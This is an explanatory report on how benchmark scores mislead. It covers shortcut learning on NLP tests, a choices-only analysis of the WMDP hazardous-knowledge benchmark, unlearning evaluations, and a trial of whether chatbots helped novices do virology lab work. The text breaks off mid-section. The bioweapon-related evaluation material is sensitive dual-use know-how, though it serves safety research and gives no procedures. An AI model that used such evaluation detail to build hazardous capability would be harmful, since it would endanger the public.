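*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that distracting text still caused trouble for GPT-4. On a sample of 250 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, adding four plausible fake paragraphs lowered its F1 from 91.1 to 77.0. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to a short logic puzzle. Some small open models, including gpt-oss-20b, solved every puzzle even with 128 extra rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64. An irrelevant rule is probably easier to dismiss than a sentence written to look like the answer, so a perfect score on these puzzles doesn't mean a model would withstand AddSent.

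Ordinary changes to a text lower scores far less. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. The F1 scores of sixteen models from BERT's generation fell by 0.2% to 1% relative to their scores on the original passages. Some of the edits also misled newer models, but the researchers had chosen those edits because the older models failed on them.

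### Word overlap and small edits

On HANS, the most informative items are the ones where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, and Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested large language models on those items. These are the accuracies for the three forms of the shortcut, with McCoy and colleagues' result for BERT:

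| Model | Year of study | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-3, with 16 examples | 2022 | 96.9 | 53.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, with three examples | 2024 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4, with no examples | 2024 | 100 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

Averaged over the three forms, accuracy rose from 12% for BERT to about 85% for GPT-4. The ordinary MultiNLI score hardly changed, from 84% for BERT to 85.6% for GPT-4. BERT had trained on MultiNLI and learned how its annotators chose labels, while GPT-4 was given only a prompt. Someone comparing the two models on the standard benchmark would have missed nearly all the improvement.

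Llama 2, a model from 2023, scored between 35% and 54% on the three forms without examples in its prompt. With three random examples from MultiNLI added, it scored below 4% on all three, worse than BERT, although its MultiNLI score stayed at 58%. A newer and much larger model can evidently still use the old shortcut, depending on how testers prompt it.

GPT-4's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. They attribute the drop to a shortcut that links negation with particular labels. Part of the drop could also come from GPT-4 reading too strictly and answering "neutral" because a premise about something else doesn't establish whether green is red.

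GPT-3 also did well on some of the expert-edited contrast sets. Si and colleagues compared it with the models that Gardner and colleagues had tested in 2020:

| Dataset | 2020 model, original | 2020 model, edited | GPT-3, original | GPT-3, edited | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 | not tested |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 86.1 | 77.0 | 88.4 |

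On film reviews, GPT-3 had almost caught up with people. On Quoref, it was still 11 points behind people, though it did better on the edited questions than the 2020 model had on the originals.

Progress was slower on DROP, the test of counting and calculating, where the 2020 model's consistency was 39.0%. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports consistency of 53.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and 35.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The 2020 model was trained on DROP and had learned the form of its answers, so the newer models may have lost some points for wording alone.

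Gill and colleagues also used CondaQA, a set of questions about negation in which each passage comes with several edited versions. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions but spared a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it. People answered correctly for every version of a passage 81.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for o3-mini and 48.5% for Llama 3.3. These are the most recent contrast-set scores available, and both models are now well behind the best ones.

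### When the answer key is in doubt

Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa, has remained difficult for longer. RoBERTa scored 44.4% on the third round in 2019. Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models on that round's development set, and even the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, did not exceed 70%. There appears to be no published score on either this test or HANS for a model from 2025 or 2026.

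A model that scores 70% may have understood some of the items it got wrong. Bowman points out that people often disagree about inference labels for good reasons. A careful reader would score zero on a test made up only of items where that reader disagrees with the majority. He concludes that absolute scores on adversarial sets are meaningless as measures of ability. That goes too far if the items have been well checked, but his argument is a good reason to want a human score on the same items.

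Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In one example, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people.

Those 100 opinions come from ChaosNLI, which collected extra labels for about 1,500 items from each of several datasets. For the MultiNLI items, the most common of the 100 answers differed from the official label 32% of the time. A model could therefore lose many points by giving the most common human answer.

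*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives scores on the same collection for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The models chose the annotators' most common label for 68% to 72% of items under the loosest requirement for annotator agreement, and for 98% to 100% under the strictest. They were therefore almost perfect on the items with a clear answer, despite overall scores near 70%. Most of the remaining improvement on MultiNLI may come from predicting how annotators will vote when they disagree.

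Models may still handle clear items inconsistently. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word that appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis, which leaves the reasoning and the right label the same. Models were about as accurate on individual variants as on the originals, but their scores fell substantially when they had to get most or all of an item's variants right to get credit for it. The two large language models they tested had only eight and nine billion parameters and dated from 2024, so it is unclear whether today's best models have the same problem.

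### Why the gaps closed

The later models may have become better at language in general. They may have seen the public test items in training. Or their developers may have trained them specifically to avoid these known mistakes. Any of these would raise the scores, but only better general ability would carry over reliably to unpublished problems.

The results for GPT-3 favor general ability as the explanation for its higher scores. Si and colleagues took the examples in its HANS prompt from MultiNLI, the dataset from which BERT had learned the overlap shortcut, and GPT-3 still did far better than BERT on the misleading items. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, RoBERTa scored 39.5% after training on ordinary question pairs, while GPT-3 scored 73.7% when given 16 of those ordinary pairs. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations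 using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had already found that models trained on general text beat models without such training on HANS.

An older GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters scored only 42.4% on PAWS, so size alone was not enough for a high score. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on code and on following instructions improved the later versions' understanding, but they call this speculation. Instruction training can include tasks much like these tests, which makes it hard to separate general improvement from targeted practice.

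To check for contamination, Madaan and colleagues trained two models of their own and searched the training data for passages that also appeared in the tests. They compared scores on all items with scores on items that had little overlap, and found almost no advantage from contamination. The check would miss a reworded copy of a test item, and it provides no direct evidence about GPT-4, whose training data is not public. But GPT-4's HANS scores are indirect evidence against simple memorization. All three kinds of item have been in the same public dataset since 2019, so a model that had memorized the answers should not get 100% on one kind and 73.5% on another.

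Contamination may matter more for other benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded benchmark questions so that they referred to things indirectly. The average score of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. GPT-4o's score didn't fall, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 83.3% to 68.7%. The indirect wording may also have made the questions harder. Familiar wording could explain part of Qwen3's lead over GPT-4o, but probably not all of it, since Qwen3 was still about nine points ahead on the reworded questions.

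Targeted training can close a gap. Wang and Bansal raised a leading system's F1 by 36.5% under several kinds of adversarial test by training it on their more varied misleading sentences, without hurting its ordinary SQuAD performance. *Power in Numbers* (2024) found that adding a single misleading sentence halved the SQuAD performance of a small model, ELECTRA-Small. Training with one such sentence per passage generalized poorly, as Jia and Liang had also found, but training with several worked better. These results don't show whether OpenAI or Meta trained their large models on similar material. On the available evidence, general ability explains most of GPT-3's improvement. The case that it also explains GPT-4's is weaker because so little is known about that model's training.

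### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman wrote *The Dangers of Underclaiming* because he thought researchers were overlooking this progress. He uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best systems sound much less capable than they are. For example, in 2020 Tal Linzen, a co-creator of HANS, supported a claim about "current deep learning systems" by citing Jia and Liang's study, which tested systems that predated BERT.

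Bowman also looked at ten papers on the abilities of pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The typical delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Careful analysis takes time, but a reader of the literature would compare the latest models' successes with much older models' failures. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

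The delay has not gone away. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that language models are still far behind people at inference across varied subjects. The evidence it discusses includes tests of BERT and two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral.

Bowman gives two reasons to worry about this. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. People who underestimate current systems will also be less prepared for what stronger ones can do, including catastrophic harm. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

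Overclaiming may have been more common than underclaiming and done more damage. The SQuAD headlines of January 2018 reached far more people than any misleading citation in a research paper. Bowman accepts that hype is a serious problem, probably worst in company publicity and the press, and he criticizes a 2018 claim of human parity in machine translation. He also thinks it is rational to distrust impressive scores after so many have led to disappointment. His paper gives examples of underclaiming but does not count how often either fault occurs, so it does not establish which was more common, and someone planning for the next few years needs to avoid both.

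### How long the improvement took

The dates of the results give an estimate of the delay between a good score on a standard test and a good score on a harder version. Systems passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD in January 2018, and they passed the human scores on SQuAD 2.0 14 months later. AddSent took longer, since XLNet was still about ten points behind people in 2019.

BERT fell ten points short on the edited film reviews in 2020, and GPT-3 matched people about two and a half years later, in October 2022. On HANS, BERT failed the misleading items in February 2019. GPT-4, released about four years later in March 2023, got about 85% of them right, more than the crowd workers had. On DROP, consistency rose only from 39.0% to 53.5% in five years.

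The announcements of 2018 were premature, but people who thought the failures of 2017 were permanent were soon proved wrong too. Four years is short enough that a government or company could be unprepared if it treats a failed test as conclusive.

Models had the ability before anyone published evidence of it. Yuan and colleagues published their results for GPT-4 on HANS in October 2024, 19 months after the model's release. A company that uses a dangerous capability evaluation to decide whether to release a model needs the result for that model before release.

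## Answering biological weapons questions from the options alone

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses should get about 25% right. In 2025, three models that saw only the options got between 50% and 55% of the biology questions right.

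### What WMDP measures

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They drew up threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would have to take, and worked out what the attacker would need to know at each step. Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would have helped attackers, so the questions cover related knowledge that Li and colleagues considered safe to release. For example, a question might be about a published laboratory method that ordinary researchers use and a weapons maker would also need.

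At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. Experts also removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The work cost over $200,000, or about $55 a question. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced a first release of 4,157 questions. The revised version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

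One use of the benchmark is to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model might be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

The other use is to check whether developers have removed such knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. Li and colleagues' own method, RMU, retrains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before. These are the models' accuracies, in percent, on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

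| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after RMU | MMLU, before | MMLU, after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | not treated | 83.4 | not treated |

Researchers still use WMDP this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measures forgetting by how far a model's accuracy falls on the biology and cyber questions. Results from both uses are easiest to interpret if a model without the knowledge would score about 25%.

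### Hiding the question

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on the biology questions with a choices-only baseline, where a model is given the answer options but not the question. This is the multiple-choice version of the hypothesis-only baseline for inference tests. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the models' scores. To guard against it, O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before the benchmark became public in March 2024. Llama 3.3 had the highest score of the three models.

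There were 405 questions, or 32% of the total, that all three models got right. Blind guessing would have produced about 20 such questions (0.25³ × 1,273), and independent guesses at the models' actual success rates would have produced about 179. The models therefore tended to succeed on the same questions, which suggests that the options in those questions contain something that many models can use.

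Removing the 405 questions leaves 868, which O'Brien and colleagues call WMDP-Bio Robust. Their figures imply that the three models' choices-only accuracy on this subset is about 34%, 29% and 27%. That is much closer to chance, but accuracy was bound to drop because the researchers removed only questions that all three models had answered correctly. One or two of the models could still answer some of the remaining questions from the options, and a stronger model may find clues that all three missed.

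How much this matters depends on how high a model scores with the questions visible. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of *g*. Its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (score − *g*)/(1 − *g*). The table compares blind guessing with guessing as well as the three models did from the options:

| Score | Share known if guesses succeed 25% of the time | Share known if guesses succeed 50% of the time |
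|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 82% | 76% | 64% |
| 95% | 93% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the questions a model can't answer from knowledge are as easy to guess as the others. A model that knows none of the answers could score 50%. Guessing from the options makes much less difference to high scores. GPT-4 could have scored 82% from the options alone only if it was far better at using them than these three models were.

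### Long answers and "all of the above"

The simplest clue is length. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues report 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. A right answer often needs qualifications to make it strictly true, and a question writer has less reason to add them to a wrong one.

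Farrell and colleagues worked with Gemma 2B, a small Google model that scored 44.0% on the biology questions. Always picking the longest option would score 42%, almost as high.

To find the questions whose answers Gemma knew, Farrell and colleagues put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 questions that Gemma got right every time. Someone guessing at random would almost never pass this check. But the longest option stays the longest in every order, so someone who always picked it would pass on 42% of the questions. When Farrell and colleagues deleted the question and left only the options, Gemma still got 39 of the 172 right in all 24 orders, and 72 right in at least 20.

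Gemma also tended to choose options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B", which are right most of the time in WMDP. It chose "All of the above" even when that was listed first, with no options above it.

The length rule makes it less clear what Li and colleagues' unlearning scores mean. A model that had lost only its hazardous knowledge could still score over 40% by picking the longest option. The three models treated with RMU scored between 31% and 34%, so they apparently failed to use even this clue. Gemma answered "A" to 62% of the questions after Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to it, compared with 25% before. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. A score near 25% is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because biology text may disrupt the model so badly that it can't take the test.

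Clues in the answer options can also make removed knowledge seem to come back. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed cybersecurity facts from a Llama model and then tried to recover them by training it on other facts from the same field. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 28 questions they analyzed. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with 14% of the other seven. They suspect that some of the apparent recovery was guessing. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time.

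Other clues appear only when the question and options are read together. One of the cyber questions asks what a setting called "max_len" does in a standard tool for finding software bugs, and only one option mentions maximum length. A choices-only baseline can't detect that clue. Feng and colleagues had shown the same limit for hypothesis-only baselines. The 868 "robust" biology questions could also contain such clues.

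### Models trained without the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues could also measure how much of a WMDP score comes from hazardous text, because they trained models from scratch with and without it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. For the strongly filtered model, they discarded documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to hazardous biology, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. For the weakly filtered model, they used a more precise filter in the last stage of training, so it saw some of the documents that the strong filter would have removed. Here are the models' accuracies with the questions visible:

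| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 that three other models answered from the options | The remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Every model did much better on the 405 questions, which O'Brien and colleagues take as confirmation that the benchmark contains patterns a model can exploit. But the strongly filtered model was 24 points behind the unfiltered one on these questions, compared with less than nine points on the other 868. If the patterns worked without any knowledge of biology, the filtered models should have done about as well on the 405 as the unfiltered one.

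The strong filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over the 25% that guessing would give, on both sets of questions. The weak filter removed about a third of that advantage on the 405 questions and half on the 868. The 405 questions therefore seem to contain clues that remain partly usable after filtering, but knowing some biology still helps a great deal.

Shortcuts make it hard to tell how much a filtered model still knows. The strongly filtered model scores 39.9%, which is 15 points better than guessing, but its lead shrinks to ten points on the 868 questions. The 15-point lead may therefore make its remaining hazardous knowledge look more substantial than it is.

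O'Brien and colleagues then used a test that presents the model with one option at a time. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. On the 1,076 questions suited to this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. This format is harder, so it may miss some weak knowledge, but the result suggests that most of the filtered models' remaining lead depended on comparing the options.

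In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous biology papers to make them false, then trained models on the results, hoping to lower their scores. The filtered models' scores often rose instead. False text should not teach a model the right answers. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit clues in the test.

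### Working out the missing question

A model can also use its knowledge to answer from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three general benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. All the models beat guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC.

The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote while answering ARC items. Some gave trivial reasons, such as choosing a number because it looked the "messiest". More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options, or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed a question and chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose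 a wrong option.

Something similar could be happening on WMDP. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain viral enzyme does. A virology student who saw only the options could recognize the enzyme from the one true description and reject the other three. The student would need real knowledge of viruses to do this, but textbook knowledge would be enough.

The high match rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model could choose an option based on a superficial clue and then invent a question to fit it. That question would still match the real one more often when the option happened to be right. The written explanations also may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although they passed three consistency checks. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat them as "soft evidence" and acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the items in training.

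*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into an automatic check for shortcuts. In one of its examples, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Another might guess that the question is about recycling, since the other three things don't break down naturally, and choose the can because people recycle cans. Both models get the item right without seeing the question, but the second uses the knowledge the item is meant to test.

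BenchMarker gives the options to three strong models and has each one choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The check reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess a different question. It takes a majority vote of the three models so one lucky guess doesn't decide the result. In the soda can example, the model that looked for the only drink would probably guess a question about drinks, so the check would count its correct answer as a shortcut, but not that of the model that guessed a question about recycling.

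This makes a large difference on some benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models got 83% of the sampled items right from the options alone, but the check found shortcuts in only 6%. It found them in 12% of MMLU items.

These figures are rough. The judging model agreed with human labels 82% of the time, while a rule that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time. The check also wrongly reports a shortcut when a model uses real knowledge to rule out three false options but can't guess the question. It misses a shortcut when a model picks an option because it is the only drink, then makes up a question about recycling to justify the choice.

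The BenchMarker audit of 12 benchmarks did not include WMDP, so it is unclear how many of the 405 biology questions have shortcuts in this narrower sense. Some probably test knowledge fairly well, and dropping all 405 could understate what a knowledgeable model can do. A developer could avoid choosing between the two versions of WMDP by reporting a model's score on all 1,273 questions, its score on the 868 left without those 405, and its choices-only baseline.

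### Tests of models that read DNA

Other biosecurity tests are for models that work with DNA or protein sequences instead of English. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn in their September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that simple statistics are enough to solve some of these tests. These statistics include a sequence's length, its composition (how often each of the four DNA letters appears) and its codon usage. Codons are three-letter units of DNA, most of which stand for an amino acid. Several codons can stand for the same amino acid, and species differ in which they use most.

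Suppose a model must separate the DNA of dangerous viruses from that of harmless ones, and the dangerous viruses in the test happen to have longer sequences. A program that only counted letters could score highly without any information about what makes a virus dangerous.

Chan and colleagues don't name the tests they have in mind or estimate how common the problem is. They also say the same test may meaningfully challenge one model but be trivial pattern matching for another. They want evaluators to control for such features and confirm that a model's performance doesn't fall sharply. Evaluators could match the dangerous and harmless sequences for length and composition. They could also report the score of a simple classifier given only the letter counts, which would serve as the equivalent of a choices-only baseline.

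## A laboratory trial of whether benchmark scores carry over

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties. The questions are about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which a beginner might otherwise have to ask an experienced colleague. That summer, Luca Righetti of METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, helped run a trial to test whether such scores carried over to a real laboratory. Beginners who could use o3 and similar models completed the full set of tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

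### Questions with several right answers

Unlike a WMDP question, which has a single right answer, a VCT question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one. An answer that gets any statement wrong gets no credit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study that used the VCT, describes how the test works.

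This format blocks the easiest shortcuts. Someone who guesses "true" or "false" for each statement gets a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. Choosing the longest option doesn't help when several statements may be true. Searching the web doesn't help much either, since Zhang and colleagues' novices scored only 5.1% with the internet but no language model.

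The wording of a statement can still reveal whether it is true, for instance if question writers add more qualifications to the true ones. If clues like this let a model judge 70% of individual statements correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would get every statement right on 0.7⁵, or 17%, of five-statement questions. That is only about five percentage points below the experts' average of 22.2%. A choices-only baseline would show how much of a model's score could come from such clues.

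The strict scoring also helps explain the experts' low scores. By the same arithmetic, an expert who judges 74% of statements correctly gets 22% of five-statement questions right. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They are working specialists, so people who score 22% can evidently still succeed in a laboratory. A model can score well above the experts and still get most of the questions wrong.

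Scores also depend on which questions a developer uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full test, apparently trimmed from the original 322, and 172 of the 279 need images. Beam's developer tested the model on the other 107, where experts averaged 21.1%. The developer cautioned that the test measures knowledge of virology, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

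### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. A program then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

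The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory from June to August 2025. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. They had to work out which methods to use and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each task as often as they liked.

The trial's five tasks together represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used only low-risk materials and a virus that doesn't cause disease. The first task was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid, and the last was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in between: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

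Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code, and two couriers who had no part in the analysis collected and mixed the two groups' samples. The researchers registered the main outcome before the participants began work, so they couldn't pick a more favorable one later. They registered the detailed analysis plan during the trial, before they learned who was in which group. After the trial, they lowered the passing mark for virus production because it had proved unrealistic, but they did so before they knew which group would benefit.

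### A small effect or none

Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about 76% of the time. The success rates for each task come from Active Site's summary of the trial, and the ratios and P values from Hong and colleagues:

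| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

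The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold of P < 0.05. The difference in success rates was closest to significant for growing cells, which the group with models also managed about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant.

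The result for growing cells is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than its P value of 0.059 suggests. Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks besides the warm-up and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. If models had no effect on any of the four, the chance of at least one P value that low would be 1 − 0.941⁴, or about 22%.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. Someone who never starts a task can't reach its later steps, so an early lead tends to persist, and the 21 results aren't independent. They do suggest that models helped people get started.

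After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and they put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. A modest benefit is the most likely interpretation, though the interval includes no benefit and some harm.

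The main result depends on so few people that two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is much more informative about large effects. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, about 21 people in that group should have completed the core tasks.

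The median forecaster had predicted 27%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. They included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. These are the median predictions for the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
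|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists overestimated the beginners most but expected models to make the least difference. The ratio they predicted, 1.3, is close to the 1.32 in Hong and colleagues' combined analysis for the core tasks. With 17 virologists, the match may be luck. They may also have understood how much of the work a chatbot leaves undone but forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

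When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half didn't change their estimate. The question covered both attacks and accidents that led to an outbreak killing at least 100,000 people or doing $1 trillion in damage, so novices with chatbots were only part of the risk.

### Why the same kind of help worked on a screen

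A study by Zhang and colleagues appeared in the same month as the trial and seems to contradict it. The study gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered questions from tests such as VCT, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, did longer tasks either with language models or with only the internet.

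Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, though the paper describes the result as 4.16 times the accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large improvement, at roughly three and a half times as many right answers. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert score.

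Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Someone answering a test question can copy what the model writes, and about 80% of the novices with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, participants had to judge whether the model's advice was right, carry it out, and work out what had gone wrong if it failed.

Novices didn't always make good use of the models, even on computer-based tests. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Novices with models did better than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge. But a few participants had found its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

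The internet was also a stronger alternative to the models in the laboratory. It was little help with VCT's troubleshooting questions, but more than half of the trial's internet-only group learned to grow human cells using it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show a beginner what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

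One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks fits this explanation. For a long virology problem, they gave everyone the scientific paper it was based on. Novices with models scored 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% scored by novices without them, so models gave no measurable advantage when both groups had the main source. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

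Even a large gain in accuracy may not be enough to finish a project. If a project requires three independent decisions, each as hard as a VCT question, a novice who gets 5.1% of such decisions right will make all three correctly in about one in 7,500 projects. At 27.7% accuracy, the rate rises to about one in 47. The chance of success is 160 times higher, but 98% of projects still fail. Most laboratory decisions are easier than VCT questions, so real success rates are higher, but each additional step that must go right still lowers the chance of success.

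### Wrong advice or unpracticed hands

One popular explanation for the trial's result was tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. On this view, the models already contained enough knowledge of biology, and the participants failed because no text could teach them the hands-on skills. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a policy research institute, tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks.

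Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at the DNA task, the only one on which the group with models had done worse. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. Nearly everyone seemed to have made a good plan, and most seemed to have then failed in the laboratory.

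But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the data using what each person had recorded in their notebook for their last attempt:

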